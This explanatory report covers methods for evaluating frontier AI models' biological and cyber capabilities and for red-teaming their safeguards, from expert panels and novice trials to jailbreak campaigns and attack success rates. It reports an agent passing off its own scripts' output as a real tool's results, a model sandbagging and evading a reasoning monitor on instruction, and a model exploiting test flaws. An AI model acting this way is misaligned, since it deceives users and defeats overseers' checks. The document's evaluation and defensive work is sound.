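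A survey is working badly if nearly every rating is the same, or if the comments praise how fluent the answers are without mentioning whether they are correct.

### Reconcile disagreements

Experts should submit their ratings before they discuss them, or the most confident expert may sway the others. The organisers can then look for the cause of each disagreement. Two experts may have received different answers to the same request, in which case someone should rerun the request several times. They may have tried tasks of different difficulty, or meant different things by a rating of 7. If they disagree about whether an answer is correct, another specialist should check it without knowing the earlier ratings.

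Averaging is a poor way to settle differences between experts' ratings. A capability evaluation is meant to establish what a model can do, so one verified success on a dangerous task matters more than several failed attempts by people who prompted the model less skilfully. The report should give the spread of ratings and any disagreement that remained after discussion. If it gives only an average, readers cannot tell whether everyone found the model moderately useful or one expert found it alarming.

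### The ChatGPT agent exercises

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI drew on three groups of experts, who were answering somewhat different questions.

| | Expert deep dives | Novel-design campaign | SecureBio's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Seven experts with backgrounds relevant to biosafety and biosecurity | Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science | Eight staff members, two of them virologists who did open-ended probing |
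| Time | 3–5 hours each | Not stated | About 10 hours for the open-ended probing |
| Model | Helpful-only | Pre-mitigation | Helpful-only |
| Main question | How well does it do dangerous tasks, and whom would it help? | Can it help create novel threats? | What can it do that o3 could not? |
| Result | Average task success of about 7.7 on a scale of 1–10 | No interaction rated "Critical" | About level with o3, but better where online research helps |

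The seven experts in the deep dives tried the agent on knowledge tasks, such as finding and troubleshooting protocols, and on agentic tasks, such as using biological design software. In the survey they scored its success at each kind of task, assessed it overall, estimated how much it would help users at various levels, and compared it with other models and resources they knew.

The average of 7.7 covers both knowledge and agentic tasks. On knowledge tasks, the agent performed at about the level of a subject-matter expert, with accurate and detailed answers. It did worse on agentic tasks, possibly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. If glitches were the cause, the panel may have underestimated what a more reliable version could do. The score also covers only tasks the experts chose to attempt, so it does not measure how likely an attacker is to succeed.

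The experts thought the agent could most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. It might reduce days of research to minutes for them. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills, and the experts saw a resourceful, persistent novice as the real threat. The agent still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. These errors provide some protection, but only while models keep making them and users fail to notice them.

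Signature Science, which works on national security questions in the life sciences, designed scenarios to test whether the model could help create new biological threats. Its experts found that the model could effectively synthesise published work on modifying and creating threats. They did not find that it gave significant uplift over existing resources in designing threats that were novel, feasible and dangerous. This is compatible with the deep dives, because a model can explain known methods very well and still be poor at inventing new ones.

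SecureBio combined open-ended probing with questions from its own benchmarks. It picked hard questions that o3 usually failed and control questions that o3 and other leading models usually answered correctly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the 10 controls correctly and failed the 15 hard questions, much like o3. On 10 World-Class Biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Since SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 typically got wrong, the gap is better evidence of the value of online research than of a difference in the two models' general knowledge of biology.

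Two incidents show why someone has to watch the model work. Partway through testing, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began to answer after about fifteen seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two other tests fell below o3's. Without a record of the agent's earlier behaviour, SecureBio might have mistaken a change in the product for a lack of ability. In the other incident, the agent failed to install or run a biological design tool that the task required, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the tool's real results. A user who could not recognise the substitution might have rated the task a success.

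The two virologists had six and ten years of laboratory experience with highly pathogenic human viruses. They found that the agent gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle background, experimental design, protocols and practical advice in a single request. SecureBio concluded that the agent could make operations easier for malicious users. None of the three groups established that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

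### SecureBio's assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 SecureBio was combining manual probing with larger sets of automated tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran four knowledge benchmarks and three agentic ones, and its own experts manually assessed the railfree version.

The launch candidate set records on three of the four knowledge benchmarks and beat every human expert on all four. On World-Class Biology it scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. When SecureBio asked it to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, its versions achieved 82% of the originals' performance on average.

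The manual assessment gave a more qualified picture than these numbers, which alone might lead a reader to conclude that the model could replace a biologist. SecureBio's experts found that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. OpenAI reports that the model managed a long scientific task and coordinated subagents (further copies of a model working on parts of a task), but had weaknesses in communication and in decisions about risk. A benchmark with fixed questions would be unlikely to reveal these weaknesses, because its designers decide beforehand what is worth asking.

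The experts' review also qualified a result for Astra. In a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, a helpful-only version of the model produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both scoring criteria. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's experts had concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability, and that its practical feasibility remained uncertain. The automated score was correct by its criteria but did not show whether the method would be useful to an attacker.

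### An expert-led assessment in cybersecurity

In a biological probe, experts usually act as the user. OpenAI gave experts a different role when it tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected software. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without human intervention, so an expert who suggested a promising line of attack would have invalidated the test.

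OpenAI's internal experts therefore supervised the model only to ensure safety and validate its results. They could not give it ideas or influence its research direction. Astra received a goal, source code, working copies of the software and standard research tools. It ran in Codex at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents.

The targets included a widely used browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the released product's security protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also produced a working attack on the hardened operating system within 12 hours. Without the experts, OpenAI might have reported a success against a weaker browser target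 than it had intended.

Irregular got a more limited result in its own tests. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Differences in targets and set-ups may explain the discrepancy, and a failure in one set-up does not disprove a verified success in another. OpenAI considered expert assessments and benchmarks together when it placed Astra at the Critical level. Two targets alone would be weak evidence that a model meets a threshold covering "many" hardened systems.

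### Why the results are lower bounds

An expert probe involves a few people testing one set-up for a few hours, so any dangerous ability they verify is a lower bound on what the model can do.

In UK AISI's simulated network attacks, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, which the institute would have missed if it had stopped at 10 million. An expert who spends an afternoon with a model could similarly miss what more time would reveal, especially if the threat model assumes an attacker who returns for weeks or months.

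The 59% figure does not apply to biology, however. OpenAI notes that extra computing power helps especially where success is easy to verify, as in many cyber tasks. A model can immediately check whether an attack on a simulated network has worked, but checking a laboratory protocol requires a laboratory.

The harness, the software around the model, also affects results. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when its harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant context as a task gets longer. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation of this kind a measurement failure.

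A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In a test by Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 kept answering correctly even when high scores might have blocked its deployment, although its reasoning in 52% of samples showed signs that it suspected an evaluation. When OpenAI told another model, Astra, to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably, and an expert reading only the model's answers would have even less evidence.

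Ratings can also be too high, so a survey score is a lower bound only if someone has verified the ability it describes. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests. Experts can also overrate a model if they accept a fluent answer or a fabricated tool result without checking it. A useful report therefore records which successes the experts verified, how many hours and tokens each task took, and whether the model was still improving when the time ran out.

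## Checking expert ratings against benchmarks and trials

Experts can verify that a model's protocol is correct, but they can only forecast novice uplift, which is how much the protocol would help a beginner, because no beginner takes part in their review. Developers can check these forecasts with benchmarks that human experts have also taken, and with trials in which novices work with and without a model.

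### How much a small panel can show

The seven experts who tried the helpful-only ChatGPT agent rated its task success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. OpenAI did not publish the spread of their scores, so estimating the average's precision requires an assumption. If the standard deviation was 1.5 points, which would put most scores between about 6 and 9, the standard error is 1.5 divided by the square root of seven, or 0.57. For seven raters, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.447 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval is 7.7 ± 1.4, or 6.3 to 9.1.

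Comparisons between models are even less precise. If a second panel of seven experts rated the next model with the same spread of scores, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.7 points to be statistically distinguishable. Halving the interval around a single average would take a panel of about 20 experts.

A larger panel reduces only random error. If all the experts overlook the same gaps in a model's instructions, adding more experts makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. The interval also does not account for any bias in how OpenAI chose the experts or how the experts chose their tasks.

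Another problem is that a rating of 7.7 has no unit. One expert may give an 8 because the model completed eight tasks in ten, another because its answers were good for a chatbot, and neither rating converts into a novice's chance of success. Organisers can anchor the scale by describing beforehand what a 3 or an 8 stands for. They can also replace it with a question such as "Of 100 biology undergraduates, how many would complete this step in a month with a search engine, and how many with the model?" A trial could then measure how far off the experts' estimates were.

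Experts asked to record each correction they make to a model's answers can record only the corrections they notice. If an answer describes a harmless procedure, the organisers can also give it to a student and have the expert watch how the student uses it.

### Benchmarks with human baselines

A benchmark has a more definite scale than expert ratings, because its designers decide in advance what counts as a correct answer and human experts can take the same test. For example, OpenAI used TroubleshootingBench for GPT-5. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves, and changed several steps of any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. The model has to identify and correct the mistake.

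The protocols are not available online, so a model that can browse can't look them up. On ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting test, OpenAI first reported a score of 43% for a helpful-only o3 with browsing, then a lower score after removing more of the contamination from answers found online.

Twelve other PhD scientists took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for models. In a group this small, that figure depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores, so a different group could easily have produced a different threshold. GPT-5's reasoning model scored highest of the models tested, but only one percentage point above o3.

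The same models can also appear better or worse than experts depending on the human baseline. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, every model in the GPT-5 comparison beat the 80th-percentile PhD scientist, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80%.

TroubleshootingBench leaves out much of what a novice would find difficult. Each question starts with an expert's description of what went wrong, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice the failure, work out which details matter, describe them to the model and then carry out its advice. A model could answer every question correctly and still be of little use to someone who cannot tell that an experiment has failed.

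Benchmarks have also become less useful for ruling out danger. They once helped companies do this because models did worse than biology experts (METR, 2026). By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A low score on an easier test of necessary knowledge is reassuring, provided the testers elicited the model's best work, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the knowledge.

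### OpenAI's novice quiz study

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also tested novices directly. Experienced red teamers without biosafety backgrounds first checked the method. OpenAI then recruited contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering fields other than biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines but no large language model (LLM) and the other with the agent.

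Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about creating either anthrax agents or the plant toxin abrin, and the rubric gave partial credit for specific and complete answers. The table shows the average scores. The differences and their intervals are calculated from OpenAI's published figures, assuming the two groups for each quiz were independent.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference (95% interval) |
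|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect exceeded a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and a d of 0.6 would be about 13 percentage points on the abrin quiz. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax.

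The p-values for abrin and anthrax are high enough to count as evidence against an effect of 0.6 or more, whereas a high p-value often means only that researchers failed to demonstrate an effect. Testing instead for an effect smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax, so the evidence is borderline for abrin and fairly strong for anthrax.

The results don't rule out a moderate effect. The published figures imply an effect size (d) of about 0.26 for abrin, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the true effect could well be 0.4 or 0.5. OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6, so it could easily miss a smaller one. OpenAI calls 0.6 a large effect, but by the usual convention it is closer to medium.

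The averages may also hide differences between people. On the abrin quiz, the standard deviation was about 27 points with the agent and 13 without, which could mean that the agent helped some novices a lot and others hardly at all. The anthrax scores show no such difference, so this may be chance. If the effect is real, it would matter for a threat model in which one unusually capable novice is enough.

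Because the novices used the protected product, even a more precise null result would not have shown whether the agent lacked the information or its safeguards blocked it. A third group using the helpful-only version could have distinguished between these explanations, since a higher score in that group would suggest that the safeguards were blocking useful information. The study is still relevant to the release decision because real attackers would also face the protected product. But OpenAI's threat model assumes an attacker who returns for weeks or months, and these novices had an hour.

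### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Someone who can write a good answer may still be unable to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of laboratory performance in 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could also use the latest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

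Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. Nine successes are too few to say much about the difference, and two more in the LLM group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 40.4% to succeed with LLMs and 18.8% without. At the success rate they saw in the group without LLMs, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

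The other results suggest a modest benefit. The LLM group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have made no difference or even made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

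In their conversations with participants, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. Participants with LLMs submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. An expert might have corrected the models' errors automatically and rated the advice highly.

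Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because beginners need to watch someone do the work. As the trial went on, participants with access to LLMs found them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

The trial may understate what a determined attacker could do with the same models. Participants had only four hours of training in LLM use, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the workflow into separate tasks, so even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not show that they could run a whole project.

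### How well experts predicted the result

The trial's results can also be used to test expert judgement directly. Before they were known, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. The group comprised 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecasts.

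| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Their two median forecasts imply an uplift of 10 points, not much more than the superforecasters' 8. Their bigger mistake was predicting a success rate for novices without LLMs that was more than four times the actual rate. Experts who underestimate how hard their own work is for beginners may also underestimate how much a model's mistakes would reduce a beginner's chances of success.

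The differences between the groups are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. The forecasters were also predicting a trial's outcome, whereas members of an expert panel have just spent hours with the model, which may improve their judgement. Experts also don't always overestimate beginners. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it.

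On this evidence, a panel's estimate of novice uplift can justify precautions or a trial, but developers should not treat it as a measurement. Experts are more reliable when judging whether an answer is correct or would help someone like themselves.

### Why a study at the computer found more uplift

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit on computer-based (in silico) tasks. Their novices worked on questions and design problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science or engineering backgrounds took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between using LLMs and using the internet alone. Another 47, who could program, did the coding and design tasks, each under only one of these conditions.

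Zhang and colleagues describe novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them. Experts without LLMs, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, scored 22.2%.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
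|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices in two cohorts |
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Questions, coding and design problems |
| Models | Mid-2025, safety classifiers off | Mid-2025, with safeguards |
| Success | Physical samples that met set criteria | Correct answers and designs |
| Main result | 5.2% with LLMs, 6.6% without | About 17% with LLMs, 5% without |
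| Estimated effect (95% interval) | Success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) | Odds of success 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |

The two estimates use different measures, which makes them look further apart than they are. If novices start from 5% accuracy, Zhang and colleagues' interval means that LLMs made success about 2.4 to 5.3 times as likely. That range just overlaps the top of Hong and colleagues' interval, so the studies do not strictly contradict each other.

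The remaining gap probably exists because a novice can get a benchmark question right without understanding the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the LLMs tended to do better. LLMs working alone often outscored the novices who used them, for example by 49.2% to 25.3% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. In a laboratory, a novice who copies the model's answer still has to find the materials, do each step by hand and notice when something goes wrong. Hong and colleagues' main outcome also required success at three difficult tasks, whereas benchmarks give credit for each question separately.

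One of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests that LLMs helped mainly by supplying knowledge. For a long virology design problem, they gave all participants the scientific paper that described the method. The LLM group scored 53.4% and the other group 58.2%, which is statistically similar. They attribute this to the paper removing the need to search the literature, which left LLMs with less to add. The result is suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

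The participants may also have differed in skill. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than Hong and colleagues' participants did.

Zhang and colleagues also write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants with LLMs "reported little difficulty" obtaining dual-use information. Their results section makes a weaker claim, that 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty" in overcoming safeguards. LLM annotators coded the participants' free-text responses, so they could have counted someone who never mentioned refusals as having had no difficulty.

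Many participants may never have encountered a refusal. OpenAI reports that refusals were rare or absent when SecureBio later tested GPT-5 with safeguards on four of the same benchmarks. The 89.6% figure therefore suggests that safeguards seldom interfered with these questions. It does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, because nobody tested how the safeguards responded to plainly dangerous requests.

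### The lack of laboratory trials with newer models

Both studies used models from mid-2025, and newer models are considerably more capable in biology. On SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 20 points higher than GPT-5. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. Anthropic's uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview used a 2026 model, but they tested trained biologists on written protocols.

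Laboratory trials are slow compared with model releases. One of the organisers of the Hong trial, writing for METR, reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that developers launched four frontier models while it was running. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check the benchmarks that developers use for individual releases. This would work only if developers could tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which they cannot do once they have published its weights.

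Until someone repeats the trial, forecasts are the best available substitute. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with LLMs would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030 (median estimates). If a new trial found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Most of these forecasters had greatly overestimated how much LLMs would help in the first trial, and they could now underestimate how much newer models would help.

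## How to red team safeguards and read the results

Red teamers' findings depend on their skill and time as well as on the safeguards, so readers can learn little from a count of successful attacks unless they know how the organisers ran the exercise.

### Name the attacker and the budget

Organisers should first decide how much the attacker they are simulating knows, what access that attacker has and how long they would keep trying. An afternoon of failed attacks is weak evidence that safeguards would stop the persistent attacker in OpenAI's biological threat model, but other attackers may be in a hurry. For one GPT-5 campaign, OpenAI asked what someone could obtain in a short time through the API, the interface developers use to build the model into their own software.

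A red team's budget can limit hours, attempts or computing costs. It should also specify what happens when the system catches a tester, since a real attacker may lose their account. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 with account bans switched off and could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor. These conditions helped the testers find flaws quickly, so the time they needed is a poor guide to how long an attacker without such access would take.

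### Fix the safeguards under test

Developers often repair safeguards while a campaign is running, so organisers need to record which version each tester attacked. If a developer updates a filter on Wednesday, attacks made on Monday and Thursday test different versions, and a success rate for the whole week doesn't accurately describe either one.

The record should cover settings as well as version numbers. UK AISI found configuration errors in OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Even an excellent filter would not have caught this content, because the content never reached it.

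### Write rubrics from the threat model

An instruction to "get something dangerous out of the model" is too vague, because a tester can satisfy it with a frightening paragraph that wouldn't help an attacker. A rubric instead lists the specific content an attacker would need at some stage of the threat model. Testers' results can be scored against it, so organisers can decide before the campaign how high a score would worry them.

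In the ChatGPT agent campaign, each red teamer chose a rubric based on the threat model's routes to a weapon and tried to score as highly as possible on it. OpenAI let testers attach several conversations to one submission if they thought these were unsafe taken together. Organisers should allow this because an attacker can collect an answer in pieces that each look harmless.

Rubrics can overcount or undercount successful attacks. When OpenAI reviewed 60 apparent successes against GPT-5, it concluded that the rubrics had wrongly counted two of them. A rubric may also omit a danger its writers did not foresee, so testers need a way to report answers that score low but still worry them.

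Testers should report excessive refusals too. The agent's red teamers flagged 25 cases in which the model seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology. If organisers ignore such cases, a developer can improve every other result by blocking the whole subject.

### Pair attackers with biologists

Few people are good at both attacking a model and judging what they get from it. In June 2025 OpenAI said that most expert red teamers lack expertise in biological risk and may be unable to judge whether an answer is harmful, while most biologists have no experience exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI was therefore working with both groups and pairing them in teams for its most sophisticated tests.

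Attackers who know no biology can report too many safeguard failures or too few when they work alone. They may count an alarming answer as a failure even though it contains an error that would ruin the experiment, or overlook a dull technical remark that supplies what a weapon-maker lacked. Biologists who have never attacked a model may accept its first few refusals and report that the safeguards held, so when they work alone they will usually report too few failures.

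Pairing attackers with subject-matter experts also improves the attack as it happens. A biologist can point out that the last answer left out the one important detail, so the attacker can pursue it next. Afterwards, a specialist who did not take part should check the scores, because testers want to believe that their own attacks worked.

OpenAI used a looser form of pairing for GPT-5's API campaign. It recruited 19 people with PhDs in biological fields. About half had substantial experience red teaming OpenAI's models, and OpenAI chose the others for their backgrounds in computational biology. All 19 could discuss their work and build on each other's discoveries in a shared channel.

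### Test the layers separately and together

If a complete system blocks a thousand attacks, red teamers can't tell from the total which layer stopped them. The model may have refused every time, leaving the filters untested. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI and let it switch off individual protections, so the team could attack one component at a time.

Testing components one at a time can miss failures that arise only in combination. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to US AISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that it at first considered useless because other protections stood in the way. When its team combined them with a different type of attack, the full sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The risk was that someone could hijack a user's session, not obtain biological knowledge,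 but in both cases a flaw that defeats only one layer is worth repairing because someone else may find a way past the next.

During the agent campaign, OpenAI also tested account enforcement by running two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process queued every active red teamer for human review, and staff then banned them all. This is encouraging, but people who attack a system all day are easier to spot than someone who asks one careful question a week.

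### Patch, retest and bring in new attackers

UK AISI and OpenAI worked in cycles from May 2025 until the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. They met about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected the way it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further.

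After each repair, testers should repeat the old attacks to confirm that the repair works and has not reopened an earlier gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its biology and cyber red-teaming campaigns. Such a result does not show how many unknown attacks remain, because a developer can always achieve it by making repairs until every known attack fails.

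Models also get better at resisting old attacks as developers train against them. ChatGPT agent responded safely to at least 98.7% of prompts in every category of StrongReject, a test that inserts known jailbreaks into prohibited requests. On challenging prompts written by red teamers with biosafety PhDs, the model alone responded safely to only 87.9%. The two tests cover different subjects, so their results are not strictly comparable, but StrongReject would have been a poor guide to how the model would fare against determined specialists. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced StrongReject with a harder test in which the attacker can adapt over several turns.

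New attackers are the best check on a repaired system. If two teams work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many attacks neither has found. Suppose one team finds six attacks and another finds five, with three in common. The second team has found half of the first team's attacks. If it has also found half of all the attacks that exist, there are ten in total, and the two teams have found eight of them. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy attacks first.

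### What the campaigns found

Besides government institutes, OpenAI used two outside groups to test its biological safeguards. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and Gray Swan is a security company that runs a platform where people compete to break models. The table summarises the results OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent and, three weeks later, for GPT-5.

| Target | Testers | Effort | Findings |
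|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 red teamers with biosafety PhDs | Not stated | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| ChatGPT agent | UK AISI | Four rounds of attack and repair | Seven universal attacks |
| GPT-5 (API) | 19 red teamers with biology PhDs | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, 3 of them practically useful to an attacker |
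| GPT-5 (API) | FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities, and a possible complete bypass with much worse output |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan's participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful attempts |
| GPT-5 | UK AISI | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which passed every layer |

Red teamers considered 110 of the 179 submissions on ChatGPT agent unsafe and sent in the other 69 because they seemed safe but deserved a second look, so 179 is not a count of successful attacks. For each of the 16 high-scoring submissions, OpenAI either fixed the underlying problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It does not say how many fell into each group, so at most 16 were serious failures. These 16 make up 9% of submissions, but that is not an attack success rate, which nobody can calculate without the number of hours or attempts.

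The three vulnerabilities FAR.AI found each defeated some, but not all, layers of the agent's defences. FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But it warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

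UK AISI's seven attacks are the most serious result for the agent, because each worked across many requests. The institute began by testing o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven. If FAR.AI's 40 hours had been the only outside test, readers might have concluded that universal attacks on the agent did not exist. UK AISI may have found them because it had deeper access, ran a longer campaign or attacked earlier versions, but the published results don't show which of these mattered.

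For GPT-5, OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts across all subjects, though much of it had little to do with biology. Two groups reported 47 weaknesses to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads. OpenAI considered ten of the weaknesses notable. Microsoft's red team ran almost a million adversarial conversations in 18 areas of harm and found that generic single-message jailbreaks rarely worked. Tailored attacks over several turns occasionally succeeded, but they took much effort and generally yielded material of moderate severity.

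OpenAI also had red teamers compare GPT-5 with o3 in biology. They judged GPT-5 safer in 60.0% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 53.2% to 66.9%). When testers tried to score as highly as possible on ten weaponization rubrics, the two models gave fairly similar results, with o3 often disclosing slightly more. These results suggest that GPT-5 is modestly safer than o3.

### Hours per finding

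The 19 testers in the API campaign spent about 380 hours and produced 46 reports, or about one for every 8 hours of work. Most reports contained some prohibited material, but OpenAI judged only three specific and actionable enough to be of practical use in developing a weapon. That is about one for every 127 hours. A team that has to process and repair findings should plan for a report every 8 hours, but the rate of actionable reports is more relevant to residual risk.

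At 40 hours a week, 127 hours is about three weeks of work for one person. This is not long for the attacker in OpenAI's threat model, who keeps trying for weeks or months. The figure is also imprecise because it rests on only three findings. If useful findings occurred at random and at a steady rate, the 95% interval would run from about 43 to 614 hours per finding.

The average may not apply to a lone attacker either. The testers had PhDs and could build on each other's discoveries. An isolated novice would have neither advantage, but a group that traded jailbreaks online would have at least the second.

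More reassuringly, OpenAI claims that its generation monitor, which checks the model's output, would have blocked all three useful answers. The testers had worked against a prototype of the monitoring system, and the phrase "would have been blocked" implies that OpenAI checked the answers against the monitor afterwards. This is good evidence that the monitor detects these answers, but weaker evidence that it would have stopped the testers, because attackers who see a block can change their approach and try again.

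### Success rates and repeated attempts

Gray Swan's participants succeeded in 277 of 28,367 attempts, an attack success rate of 0.98%. Attackers can try repeatedly, so even a low success rate per attempt can give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.98%, the chance is about 9% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

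Real attempts are not independent, because people differ in skill and learn from what works. Suppose that one attacker in ten succeeds on 9.8% of attempts, the other nine never succeed, and all make the same number of attempts. The overall success rate is still 0.98%. After 100 attempts each, the skilled attacker has almost certainly succeeded and the other nine have failed, so an attacker picked at random has a 10% chance of having succeeded, instead of 63%. This is not much reassurance for developers who worry about the most capable attacker, because that attacker's chance has risen from 63% to nearly 100%.

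OpenAI sorted the 277 successes into six distinct types of jailbreak. Anyone who learned one of these methods could expect to succeed far more often than once in a hundred attempts, at least until OpenAI fixed the flaw. To interpret an attack success rate, a reader therefore needs to know who made the attempts, how many methods account for the successes, and whether an "attempt" means one message or a whole conversation.

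### What a clean sample leaves open

OpenAI examined 60 cases, ten of each of the six types. The generation monitor would have blocked 58 of them. The other two were the rubric errors, in which the answer was not really a success, so OpenAI found no misses among the genuine cases.

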